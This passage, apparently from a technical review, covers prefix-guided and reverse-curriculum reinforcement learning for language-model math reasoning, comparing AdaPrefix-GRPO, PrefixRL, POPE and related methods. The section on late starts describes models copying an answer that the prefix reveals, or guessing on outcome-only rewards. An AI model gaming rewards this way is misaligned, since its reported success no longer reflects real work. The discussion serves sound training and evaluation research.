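The limit matters because the measurements are noisy. If the second measurement had been 69% instead of 65%, the formula would have given −0.40, which is not a possible ratio. When two measurements are almost equal, the program uses binary search instead, as it did in 4 of the 24 updates in Beliaev's run.

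A shared ratio can still leave some problems too easy and others too hard, so Beliaev gives each problem a fixed offset. Before training, the model makes four attempts at every problem with the starting base ratio. Harder problems then get up to 0.15 more than the base ratio and easier ones up to 0.15 less. When the base ratio is 0.50, the hardest problems get 0.65 and the easiest 0.35.

The offsets never change, and four attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. A problem with a true success rate of 50% will appear completely solved or completely unsolved one time in eight.

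Finally, a ceiling on the ratio removes the prefixes by the end of training. The ceiling stays at its maximum for the first 80% of training and then falls linearly to zero. In a 240-step run, it begins to fall at step 192 and has fallen halfway by step 216. The average success rate drops below 50% towards the end, but the model finishes by practising on complete problems.

### What the feedback gained

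Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard math problems and tested it without prefixes on 1,000 others from the same collection. Every method had the same training compute budget.

| Method | Held-out problems | MATH-500 | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.1% | 63.7% | 3 |
| GRPO, 16 answers per problem | 31.7% | 64.2% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 33.1% | 64.7% | 1 |
| Fixed prefixes | 36.2% | 65.4% | 3 |
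| One ratio, falling from 0.8 to 0 | 36.8% | 67.4% | 1 |
| AdaPrefix-GRPO | 48.2% | 70.1% | 3 |

AdaPrefix-GRPO's 12-point lead over fixed prefixes on the held-out problems is much larger than chance would plausibly produce. It also scored higher than fixed prefixes on MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems, but those differences were not statistically significant. The falling ratio is a simplified version of Huang and colleagues' schedule. It leaves out their training on prefix tokens, which produced most of their gain, so the table does not show how their full method would compare.

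Attempts with a prefix are shorter, so AdaPrefix-GRPO made about 2.1 passes through the training problems on a budget that allowed GRPO one. In a single-run comparison, GRPO remained far behind even when it was given up to twice as much computation to match AdaPrefix-GRPO's number of training steps, so extra practice does not explain the lead. The budget leaves out the attempts used to set the starting ratio and the offsets, but a rough count from the published settings suggests that they would add about 8%, too little to change the result.

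In further tests, adding the final removal of prefixes to the fixed-length method raised its score only to 38.7%. Feedback without the offsets reached 45.3%, and the offsets added 2.9 points. Each variant was trained only once, and the scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so feedback clearly helped, but it is unclear whether the offsets did.

The falling ratio and the version without offsets both give every problem the same prefix ratio at any given moment, so the 8.5-point difference between them must come from how that ratio changes over time. A trainer who already knew the right schedule could presumably set it before training, but feedback lets the trainer find it during the first run.

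Feedback made less difference in Zhu and colleagues' work. Their full method shortened training by 101 steps in the mathematics test, while a version that always restarted halfway through the earlier attempt shortened it by 80. They restart only problems that the model solves some of the time but not always, and for these a halfway start is often already reasonable.

Their measurements also show that controlling the average success rate doesn't control the rate on each problem. The restarted groups averaged a success rate very close to 50%, yet in 27% of them the answers were still all correct or all wrong. If every problem had been at 50%, this would have happened in fewer than 1% of groups. The share was 51% for ordinary groups, so the restarts still helped a great deal.

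Beliaev also varied the target success rate:

| Target | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 41.9% | 44.7% | 46.5% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 45.1% | 43.8% |

Only the 50% result is an average of three runs. The differences between 37.5%, 50% and 62.5% could be due to chance, but the extreme targets did worse. Even the worst target beat fixed prefixes by almost six points.

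Amani and colleagues found a smaller effect when they varied AdaBack's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The highest thresholds slowed learning at first, but after about 12,000 training iterations the results were almost the same. Beliaev's runs, by contrast, lasted about 240 steps. The target may mainly affect how fast a model learns, and so matter most when the computing budget is small.

AdaPrefix-GRPO's gain over GRPO shrank as the model grew. On the held-out problems, it was 22.2 points with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 18.1 with the 1.7-billion one and 9.2 with the four-billion one. Beliaev had expected this, because smaller models fail completely on more of these problems. The method might help larger models more on harder problems, but he did not test that. It also added 10.8 points with Qwen3.5-2B and 8.2 with a Gemma 4 model.

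Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model failed all 16 attempts at some of the problems. After training, it solved about 17% of these on a single unaided attempt. The model may already have been able to solve some of them, since a problem with a 2% success rate produces 16 failures in a row 72% of the time. Beliaev doesn't report this figure for GRPO. But on the held-out problems, the model solved 56.3% within 16 attempts after AdaPrefix-GRPO and 35.1% after GRPO, which suggests that the method did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

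### Where to cut, how often to adjust and how to end at zero

Cutting the solution between sentences is a sensible default. Beliaev got 48.2% this way and 46.8% when he cut at the exact token, though the second figure comes from one run and the difference could be chance. Wang and colleagues also move each cut to the nearest sentence or formula boundary.

Measuring a prefix by surprisal rather than by length could help with solutions that depend on one unlikely idea. If half of a solution's surprisal lies in a single lemma, the cut that leaves half the surprisal will fall close to that lemma, wherever it appears. Finding such a cut takes only one pass of the model over the solution.

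*Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) also uses the model's own predictions. It uses solutions from smaller models to push the main model away from its usual way of reasoning. At first the main model is very uncertain about what comes next, but it soon adapts to the unfamiliar solution. The method ends the prefix just before the largest drop in this uncertainty. According to the paper, if a prefix is too long, the model may only have to copy out the final answer.

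For an agent, the natural place to cut a solution is between actions, and Zhu and colleagues measure their prefixes in completed actions. *Agent-G²* (2026) notes that researchers have evaluated prefix methods almost exclusively on mathematics, so there is less evidence about agent tasks.

How often the ratio can be adjusted for each problem depends on how often that problem comes up. With only two or three visits, a separate search for each problem makes little progress. In the example above, three updates narrowed the ratio only to between 0.30 and 0.80. A shared ratio, perhaps with offsets, works better in that case. With dozens of visits, separate limits for each problem become practical.

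The program should not change the prefix ratio every time the success rate fluctuates. Zhu and colleagues average the success rate over many groups and leave the ratio alone while the average is between 47% and 53%. Outside that range, they change the ratio by 0.05 and then wait five more updates before changing it again.

The model also needs practice without any prefix, ideally throughout training. AdaBack starts from the question alone 10% of the time, because its developers found that learning was slower without such episodes. Huang and colleagues tried a version in which all eight attempts began from the same prefix and the model learned only from what it wrote. This version averaged 33.8%, compared with 45.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and they think the model had come to rely too much on the prefix.

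Removing the prefixes gradually at the end also seems to help, though the evidence is thinner. AdaPrefix-GRPO scored 48.2% with a falling ceiling on prefix length and 44.8% in one run without it. Even without the ceiling, the feedback shortened the prefixes as the model improved, and the easiest fifth of the problems had no prefix by the middle of training.

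## Testing whether the skill carries over to the whole task

Practice without a prefix matters because the prefix may supply the part of the solution that the model can't produce, and a model that only practices completing solutions may never learn to start one.

The chance of solving a problem unaided is roughly the chance of finding the right opening times the chance of finishing from there. Suppose a model finds the right opening once in 10,000 attempts and finishes correctly from there 5% of the time. If training raises the 5% to 90%, unaided success rises 18-fold, from one in 200,000 to about one in 11,000, but the model still almost never solves the problem.

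A neural network uses the same parameters for every state, so practice from late states may also improve or worsen how the model begins the task. This could not happen if the model stored a separate rule for each state, as the agent does on the blind cliff walk.

How much a success depends on the help also matters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, compare two hints for a model that fails to simplify an expression. "Try factoring the left-hand side" suggests something the model might have thought of by itself. A hint that writes out the factors does the critical step for it. They prove that

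$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho},$$

where $p_h$ is the success rate with the hint, $p$ is the rate without it, and $\rho$ is the *hint reliance*. To compute $\rho$, they take the model's correct hinted answers and average the logarithm of how many times more likely the hint makes each one. If the model succeeds half the time with a hint and $\rho$ is 2, its unaided success rate is at least 6.8%. If $\rho$ is 10, the guarantee falls to about 0.002%.

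The inequality describes a model at one moment, so we can't use it to predict the effect of training. Xia and colleagues use it to train a second model, which writes the hints and gets a higher reward for hints with low reliance. They divide $\rho$ by the length of the answer, which makes it a practical score but no longer a strict bound. They report better results on two models than with ordinary GRPO and earlier hint methods.

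### Problems the model had failed 512 times

Setlur and colleagues tested PrefixRL on 1,000 competition problems that Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts, even after they had trained it to reason at length. With further sampling, the model eventually solved each one. They then trained it on a mix of the 1,000 original problems and 3,000 versions that began with 40–80% of the solution it had found.

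All the following scores are for problems without a prefix:

| Test | Model | Result with PrefixRL | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | Llama | 45 points higher | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
| Training problems | Qwen3-4B | 30 points higher | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | Llama | 12 points higher | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | Llama | 61.3%, up from 38.2% | Not stated |
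| HMMT 2025, one attempt | Llama | 49.4%, up from 29.2% | Not stated |

AIME and HMMT are American mathematics competitions for school pupils. The 38.2% cannot be the score for SFT followed by reinforcement learning, because PrefixRL beat that method by 12 points, not 23. In the first three comparisons, both methods had the same computing budget, including the computation used to find the solutions. PrefixRL also reached the same accuracy on the training problems with about half as much computation.

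The gains on the training problems are the largest but also the hardest to interpret. Judging by the published settings, each problem came up about 50 times across its four versions, and the verifier checked only the final answer, so the model may have memorized some answers. The AIME result avoids this difficulty, but the test has only 30 problems, so 12 points correspond to three or four of them.

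Beliaev found a much smaller advantage when he ran PrefixRL on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On his held-out problems, it beat SFT followed by GRPO by only three points. The two were also close on other tests:

| Training | AIME 2024 and 2025 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then GRPO | 11.0% | 39.8% | 91.8% |
| PrefixRL | 13.7% | 43.1% | 90.4% |

None of these differences is clearly larger than chance would produce. His test was also less favourable to the method, because the untrained model already solved 23% of the held-out problems and each training problem came up far less often than in Setlur and colleagues' runs. The advantage of fixed prefixes over imitation may therefore depend on very hard problems and enough time to practise them.

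The prefixes can come from another model. Llama learned about as well from Qwen's solutions as from its own, and Qwen's took less computation to find. Training Qwen on Llama's solutions worked less well. Setlur and colleagues suggest that solutions from Llama, the weaker model, contain fewer steps that reveal a useful strategy.

### Training without ever starting at the beginning

PrefixRL also trains on the original problems, so its main results can't show whether practice on endings improves openings. Setlur and colleagues therefore ran separate experiments in which every training episode began with a prefix. They call any resulting improvement on the whole problem *back-generalization*.

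In the first experiment, the model trained with prefixes from a limited band of lengths and was then tested with prefixes of every length, including no prefix at all. Accuracy rose first near the lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on problems without a prefix. When the band contained only very long prefixes, the improvement took much longer to reach problems without a prefix, but it was measurable after 800 training steps.

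The improvement carried over to the whole task less reliably when the prefixes came from another model family. When Llama trained only on long prefixes from Qwen, its unaided accuracy improved little even after 800 steps. A trainer who uses solutions from another model should therefore include some short prefixes.

In the second experiment, Setlur and colleagues tested whether the model was just learning to repeat what the prefixes contained. They trained it on prefixes of one solution to one hard problem and counted how often its answers named particular theorems. More than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model mentioned it in about 90% of its continuations. That share fell steadily during training, while mentions of a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of answers, became more common.

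The same changes appeared early in the model's unaided answers, a part it had never practised. So training on endings changed how the model began its answers and moved it away from the approach in the prefix. This is the most direct evidence against the worry about openings, but it comes from keyword counts on very few problems, and an answer can name a theorem without using it.

The third experiment replaced the prefix with a different problem and its full solution. In one problem, a league has 30 teams in divisions of 16 and 14, and the teams in each division have already played one another. The task is to find the smallest number of games at which every team can have played the same number, after some matches between the divisions. The other problem asks when it might be impossible to add friendships among 300 people so that everyone has the same number of friends. Both are about graphs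 in which every point must have the same number of connections.

The model was trained on the league problem, with the friendship problem and its solution placed first in the prompt. When it was tested afterwards on each problem alone, at least one of four attempts was correct 63% of the time on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem. Direct training on the league problem reached only 18% on that problem and transferred little to the other. The extra problem in the prompt brought no such benefit when the two problems were unrelated.

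The 60% is better evidence than the 63%. A model that practises one problem repeatedly can learn its answer, but training never rewarded an answer to the friendship problem. The probability the model gave to the worked solution barely changed, and it solved the problem in different words, so it had not memorized that text either. Still, the result comes from one pair of related problems, and Setlur and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how hard the problems were at the start.

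### POPE: the shortest prefix that works

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, use solutions written by people and reveal as little of them as possible. Their procedure is as follows:

1. They select problems that the model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fails in all 128 attempts.
2. They try several evenly spaced prefixes of each solution and keep the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
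3. They put the prefix in the prompt, with an instruction to study the partial solution and continue from it.
4. They train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems. The prefixes never change.

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles particularly when a training set mixes hard problems with easy ones. Qu and colleagues trained a model on one hard problem and one unrelated easy problem. The model quickly mastered the easy one, but took much longer to learn the hard one than when it trained on the hard one alone. They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which a network keeps improving where it already earns rewards, at the expense of everything else.

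These are their main results, all without guidance at test time:

| Training | Hard training problems, 1 attempt | Hard training problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
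| POPE, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

When training used only hard problems, guidance raised the success rate by two percentage points for a single attempt and by almost ten for 16 attempts. Its larger benefit was reducing interference from easy problems. When these were added to training, the success rate on the hard set fell to 2.2% with ordinary training but remained at 14.0% with POPE.

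The benefit on new problems was smaller. On AIME, including the easy problems in training raised the score by 12 points, and guidance then produced almost no further gain. On the harder HMMT, guidance added 3.4 points when the easy problems were already in the training set.

Qu and colleagues say their model needs only a fixed prefix, not a curriculum of changing lengths. Their results show that fixed prefixes can work, but they did not test whether changing the lengths would work better. In Beliaev's experiments, AdaPrefix-GRPO beat fixed prefixes by 12 points on held-out problems. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for gradually removing hints, with models averaging 62.6 on unaided tests, compared with 60.8 when the hints stayed fixed. The paper presents this as evidence that models don't come to depend on hints, but some dependence would also produce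 this result.

### Why practice on endings can improve beginnings

Qu and colleagues explain POPE's success by *stitching*. Guidance takes the model to states from which it can earn a reward, and the model learns to finish from there. An unguided attempt then only has to reach one of those states, rather than discover the whole solution. When it reaches one, the reward also reinforces the steps that led there.

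This would help little if the model almost never reached those states without guidance. Qu and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes them easier to reach. A reasoning model often restates what it has read, checks earlier steps or goes back and tries again. During guided practice, it therefore also visits states near the start of the problem, some of which resemble those an unguided attempt might reach.

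They tested this by changing the instruction to tell the model to continue from the next step without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning the partial solution. After training with the new instruction, the model did better on the guided problems but worse on the unguided ones, measured over 32 attempts. In one example, an unguided answer after normal training resembled the guided solution in several respects, while an answer after training with the new instruction took a different route.

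The result also fits Xia and colleagues' analysis. A continuation that restates its assumptions could answer the original question by itself, while one that begins in the middle makes little sense without the prefix. The result is also a practical warning, because the instruction that looked better during guided practice was worse for the actual goal.

Setlur and colleagues argue that stitching is not the whole explanation. In its simplest form, stitching would leave the network's openings unchanged until an unguided attempt succeeded and training reinforced it. Their back-generalization experiments included no unguided attempts in training, yet the network's unguided openings changed. They conclude that practice on endings alters representations the network also uses at the start.

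The two accounts are closer than this suggests. Setlur is a lead researcher on both projects, and both papers suggest that a model can backtrack from a prefix into internal states similar to those at the beginning of the problem. Stitching plausibly explains much of the gain in ordinary use, where training includes whole problems, but shared representations are needed to explain why openings changed when training included no openings. Neither project measured the internal states directly, so this part of the explanation is still a hypothesis.

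### Copying the same solutions

A trainer who has recorded solutions could simply fine-tune the model on them before reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues tried two versions of this, one using the full human solutions and the other using the same prefixes as POPE, with each prefix followed by a correct ending that the model had written itself.

| Training | Hard training problems, 1 attempt | Hard training problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt |
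|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| SFT on human prefixes with the model's own endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |

Both versions scored below the untrained model's 48.1% on AIME. The paper is unclear about whether these scores include the reinforcement learning that was meant to follow. In a separate comparison that does include it, the second version still solved fewer hard problems than POPE throughout training.

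The main damage is a loss of variety. Fine-tuning repeatedly on one solution per problem pushes the probability of each recorded token towards 1, which lowers the model's *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain it is about its next token. In Setlur and colleagues' runs, entropy fell sharply during fine-tuning and then to as little as 0.01 during reinforcement learning, roughly the value for a model that gives one token a probability of 99.9%.

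This hurts reinforcement learning because near-identical attempts tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves no difference in outcome to learn from. Stopping the fine-tuning early avoids this collapse, but according to Qu and colleagues, the model then doesn't write reliably in either its own style or the style of the solutions.

LUFFY, a method by Yan and colleagues (2025), instead adds a recorded solution to the group during reinforcement learning. In the version that Setlur and colleagues tested, each group contained seven of the model's own answers and one recorded solution. If all seven fail, the average reward is 1/8, so the recorded solution has an advantage of +0.875 and each failed answer has an advantage of −0.125, before any division by the standard deviation. The group now provides a training signal, but the positive part of the update pushes the model towards text that it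 would hardly ever write.

PrefixRL beat LUFFY by more than ten points on AIME, HMMT and a set of olympiad problems, for every number of attempts up to 64. Setlur and colleagues tuned one of LUFFY's settings for this comparison, but ran LUFFY only in their own training system. Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably on their problems with human solutions, and left it out of their results.

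Setlur and colleagues also tried *importance weighting*, which adjusts each recorded token's influence according to how likely the current model is to write it. For unlikely solutions, these weights can be as small as a thousandth and vary greatly. The updates eventually jumped in size, and the training reward collapsed. PrefixRL avoids the problem by masking the recorded text.

Fine-tuning works better when the model first puts the solution into its own words. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model reads part of a human solution as a hint but writes its own answer from the beginning. It is then fine-tuned on its correct answers, including those it wrote without help, before ordinary reinforcement learning.

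Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems from a collection of 4,428 olympiad questions and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the harder BeyondAIME. Reference-guided fine-tuning gave reinforcement learning a better start than no fine-tuning and led to higher final accuracy on all three tests. Fine-tuning only on the model's unaided successes sped up early learning but led to lower final accuracy, which on BeyondAIME was below that of reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning on the original human solutions did much worse.

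Reference-guided fine-tuning kept its advantage when the model had many attempts per problem, so fine-tuning need not destroy the variety of a model's answers. Qu and colleagues' second version used the same base model, and its examples also contained much of the model's own writing, but they began with human text that the model was trained to imitate. That may be why it failed where Wu and colleagues' method succeeded, although the training problems also differed. Wu and colleagues plot accuracy against training steps, which leaves out the compute used to generate the guided answers. There is no basis for ranking their method against PrefixRL or POPE without a direct comparison.

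The same solutions can also supply hints during reinforcement learning. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compresses a solution into hints of several strengths and uses them only when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. The model therefore practices more on the original task, without hints, but the trainer needs a way to write hints that help without giving the solution away.

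### How far the learning reaches

"Held-out" can mean anything from a reworded training problem to an unrelated one. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, measured transfer at several distances from 64 programming problems. They compared fine-tuning on reference solutions with ordinary GRPO, at points in training where both solved about 70% of the original problems:

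| Test | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training problems, in Python | 26% | 69% | 71% |
| The same problems, in C++ | 24% | 44% | 63% |
| The same task in a new story | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Different problems of the same type | 24% | 18% | 32% |
| Recent problems chosen without regard to type | 22% | 20% | 34% |

The methods are matched on the training problems, so the comparison shows how far each one's learning transfers. Fine-tuning helped in another programming language, but not when the story changed. GRPO improved performance at every distance from the training problems.

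That result supports learning from rewards over copying, but not every kind of help during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO with hints. It learned the training problems faster, but its gains carried over less well to distant problems, so faster progress in training is not evidence of broader learning. The weaker carry-over conflicts with the held-out gains of PrefixRL and POPE. One possible reason for the difference is that the untrained model already solved a quarter of these programming problems, so hints were less necessary than on problems with almost no successes.

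### Running a fair test

The final test should contain no prefix, no hint and no instruction that refers to one. It should also use the same prompt, length limit and sampling settings for every method. A trainer who wants to measure back-generalization itself must also keep unaided attempts at whole problems out of training. If training does include them, a second run should contain the same number of unaided attempts but no prefixed ones, to show how much of the improvement comes from unaided practice.

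Every method should have access to the same solutions, so the baselines should include fine-tuning on them before reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues' results suggest adding a version in which the model rewrites the solutions before it is fine-tuned on them.

Matching the number of training steps is not enough, because a step with long prefixes requires less writing. Setlur and colleagues estimate computation with a common approximation for language models,

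$$\text{operations} = 2N D_{\text{sample}} + 6N D_{\text{update}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D_{\text{sample}}$ is the number of tokens the model processes while producing answers, and $D_{\text{update}}$ is the number it processes while learning from them. Searching for solutions adds $2N$ operations for every token in every attempt, including the failures.

This search can be a large part of the total computation. Suppose an eight-billion-parameter model needs 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each for every one of 1,000 problems. The search takes about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. A training run of 400 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight answers of the same length for each, takes about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$. Leaving out the search would omit more than a third of the total. If people or a larger model wrote the solutions, the trainer should report that work separately.

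A single success rate can also hide what a model has learned. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another solves only half the problems, but solves those every time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 64 attempts per problem, the first solves nearly all of them and the second still solves half. Fine-tuning can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@64, as it did in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, so the test should report both.

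Wu and colleagues estimate pass@k from 1,024 answers per problem. If $c$ of $N$ sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. With four correct answers out of 256, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is about 69%. The verifier checks only the final answer, so lucky guesses can raise pass@k, particularly when there are few possible answers.

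The test problems should include some from the same source as the training set, some from elsewhere and some easy ones. Results on the training problems can still show whether the method made hard problems learnable, but they need a control. Qu and colleagues chose problems that their model had failed 128 times, yet in a later test the same untrained model solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts. Part of any apparent improvement on such problems is therefore probably due to chance in how the problems were selected. The trainer should retest the untrained model and the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same number of attempts.

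## When it fails or adds nothing, and how to tell

If a reverse curriculum does badly in a fair test, the training logs often show why, if they record the success rate separately for each starting point. The average over all starting points can be high even when the learner fails every attempt from the task's normal start.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain over ordinary training | The learner already solves most training problems | Before training, count the problems with no correct attempt | Harder problems, or ordinary training |
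| The start stops moving back | A hard step, a gap between cuts, or a solution the learner can't follow | Test the stuck problem from many cuts | More cuts, or another solution |
| Success from late starts only | The prefix gives away the answer | Ask for an answer at once, without reasoning | Cut before the answer appears |
| Good scores in training, poor ones unaided | Prefixes never withdrawn, or practice from states the learner doesn't reach | Test without prefixes throughout training | Whole problems in the mix, and prefixes that shrink to nothing |
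| Lower success with the prefix than without | A flawed or unsuitable prefix | Compare the two success rates | A better prefix, or deliberate training in recovery |
| Prefix lengths barely adapt | Each problem comes up too rarely | Count the visits per problem | A shared ratio, or a small active set |
| Training cannot begin | No known solution | Look for solutions in earlier runs and other models | More search, or a different method |

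### No gain over ordinary training

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on GSM8K and then trained it with PPO. In one version, the model started each problem near the end of a recorded solution. Whenever it solved a problem, the program removed one more of the given steps before the next attempt at that problem. This did no better than ordinary PPO.

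They blame limited exploration. The fine-tuned model could already solve 72% of the test problems within 96 attempts, and ordinary PPO raised this only to 77%. They expected a reverse curriculum to help more on harder problems with longer solutions.

The model and the task can't be the whole explanation, because Xi and colleagues did find a gain under very similar conditions. They also used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GSM8K and PPO, and their starting scores were almost the same:

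| Training | Havrilla and colleagues | Xi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41% | 41.6% |
| Then PPO from the question | 44% | 44.7% |
| Then PPO with the start moving back | No better than PPO | 47.7% |
| Then PPO from mixed starts | Not tested | 50.5% |

The schedules differed. If Havrilla and colleagues used their usual PPO settings, each problem came up about nine times. Moving the starting point of a five-step solution back to the question would have taken at least half of those visits, leaving little practice on whole problems. Xi and colleagues' best version included whole problems from the beginning of training.

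The rewards differed too. Havrilla and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, while Xi and colleagues gave partial credit for wrong answers that were numbers. Without partial credit, Xi and colleagues' mixed version scored 44.6%, no better than ordinary PPO. So the two studies conflict less than they seem to. On short arithmetic problems, the benefit is small enough to depend on the schedule and the reward settings.

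Amani and colleagues found no gain from AdaBack in two cases where ordinary training was easy. Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct solved nearly all the MATH training problems within a few hundred iterations, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores on GSM8K levelled off after only a few iterations. The researchers suspect that the models had seen similar problems in pretraining, but they did not test this. AdaBack helped the one-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a great deal on GSM8K, so the data set alone doesn't determine the outcome.

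A trainer can check whether prefixes are likely to help before training by sampling eight answers to each of a few hundred problems. If the model gets at least one right on almost all of them, prefixes will add little. If the model solves the training problems but fails on new ones, easier starts won't help either, and it probably needs more varied problems.

Too much fine-tuning beforehand can also limit what reinforcement learning adds. Havrilla and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with two and four passes through the recorded solutions. In 96 attempts at each training problem, the two-pass model found an average of 3.7 different correct solutions, and the four-pass model found 2.9. PPO then raised the two-pass model's accuracy from 36% to 43% and the four-pass model's from 41% to 44%. The two-pass model ended with almost the same accuracy and was more likely to solve a problem within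 96 attempts (80% against 77%).

### The start stops moving back

Salimans and Chen could not move the start all the way back to the beginning of the game on *Gravitar* or *Pitfall*, and someone training a model on thousands of mathematics problems will usually find some that get stuck in the same way. The most useful check is to have the model attempt a stuck problem perhaps 32 times from each of a dozen points along the known solution.

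If success is high from one cut and near zero from the next one back, the difficulty lies between them. Suppose the model has to write two new steps between those cuts and gets each right 10% of the time. It then gets both right in 1% of attempts, so a group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of containing at least one success. Adding a cut between the two steps leaves only one new step to write from there, which raises that chance to 57%. If there is only one step between the cuts, the trainer can make more attempts, look for a solution that splits that step into smaller ones, or set the problem aside until the model has improved.

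If the model fails even from the last cut, the verifier may be rejecting correct endings, or the model may not understand the solution. Beliaev warns that prefixes cannot rescue "a reference path the model is unable to follow". A solution from another source, or one the model has rewritten in its own words, may work better. When a robot's starts spread outwards from the goal, an irreversible action can also prevent it from returning to the goal.

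The success rate may also rise and fall from cut to cut. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave models increasing amounts of worked reasoning. For 68–75% of problems, a model that succeeded with one amount sometimes failed with more, apparently because the extra reasoning could distract it. This figure counts problems with at least one such failure, so it isn't directly comparable to Beliaev's finding that a longer prefix lowered the success rate in about 6% of comparisons. If each comparison independently has a 6% chance of showing a drop, a solution with 20 comparisons will show at least one drop 71% of the time.

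Such drops can cause a search for the right length to fail, because the search assumes that more help is never worse. If a distracting passage begins halfway through a solution, the program may respond to each failure by revealing more of that passage. Skipping the bad cuts or replacing the solution avoids this.

### Success from late starts only

A recorded solution often contains its answer well before the end. In the mug problem, a long solution might reach £124 after 80% of the text, and the rest might be checking. A model that starts 90% of the way through only has to copy the number, so it gets no practice in reasoning.

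Outright copying mostly wastes computation, because the model learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts copy the right answer. Partial guessing does more harm, because the update rewards whatever reasoning came before a lucky guess. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random is right half the time, which is the success rate that many schedules aim for. With eight attempts, AdaBack would count such a problem as solved about 64% of the time and shorten the prefix. Beliaev removed questions with only two possible answers from his training set.

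The closest measurement of this habit comes from a different kind of training, in which models learn to copy worked reasoning. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models trained on reasoning whose writer had seen the correct answer with models trained on reasoning whose writer had not. The trained models then solved new problems without seeing any answers. In one comparison, the correct answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning 48.7% of the time when the writer had seen the answer, and 36.5% of the time when the writer had not. The model trained on the first kind of reasoning also wrote longer answers and scored worse.

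This shows that seeing answers can change how a model reasons later, but those models were trained to imitate the informed text. A reverse curriculum that masks its prefixes doesn't train on the supplied text, so the effect may be smaller.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) classes reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right with a hint and wrong without it. That test is too strict for a reverse curriculum, where the trainer gives prefixes because the model fails without them. A fairer check is to give the model the prefix and ask for the answer with no further reasoning. If the model does as well as when it reasons, it had nothing left to work out after the prefix.

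*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) asks a second model to predict the answer from the question and the reasoning. A trainer could use this test on the finished solution to see whether the reasoning supports the answer. The second model should also try the question alone, since it may not need the reasoning.

The simplest remedy is to search each solution for its final answer and always cut before the answer first appears. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests penalizing bad reasoning during training as well, because a reward for the final answer alone is the same whether the model derived the answer or found it by guessing and checking. The paper presents the link between such rewards and guessing as a conjecture and doesn't test it in a training experiment.

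### Good scores in training, poor ones unaided

The gap between training scores and unaided scores should shrink as the prefixes get shorter. If it stays wide, the trainer should first check how many recent episodes started from the question alone. Setlur and colleagues found that training on the later steps of solutions can improve the early steps too, but training should still include problems with no prefix, as AdaBack and Beliaev's method do.

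If the model has had plenty of unaided practice, it may be training from states that it never reaches by itself. The hint reliance $\rho$ of Xia and colleagues can help to show this, because it splits into two parts:

$$\rho = \ln\frac{p_h}{p} + \mathrm{KL}.$$

The first part compares the success rates with and without the prefix. The KL term measures how much the model's correct answers with the prefix differ from its correct answers without it. Suppose the model succeeds 50% of the time with a prefix and 5% without, and $\rho$ is 8. The success rates account for 2.3, which leaves 5.7 for the difference between the answers. The prefix is therefore leading the model to a kind of solution that it rarely writes unaided. A shorter prefix, or one from the model's own successful attempts, should work better. The split requires a measurable unaided success rate, so it can't be calculated for problems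 that the model never solves.

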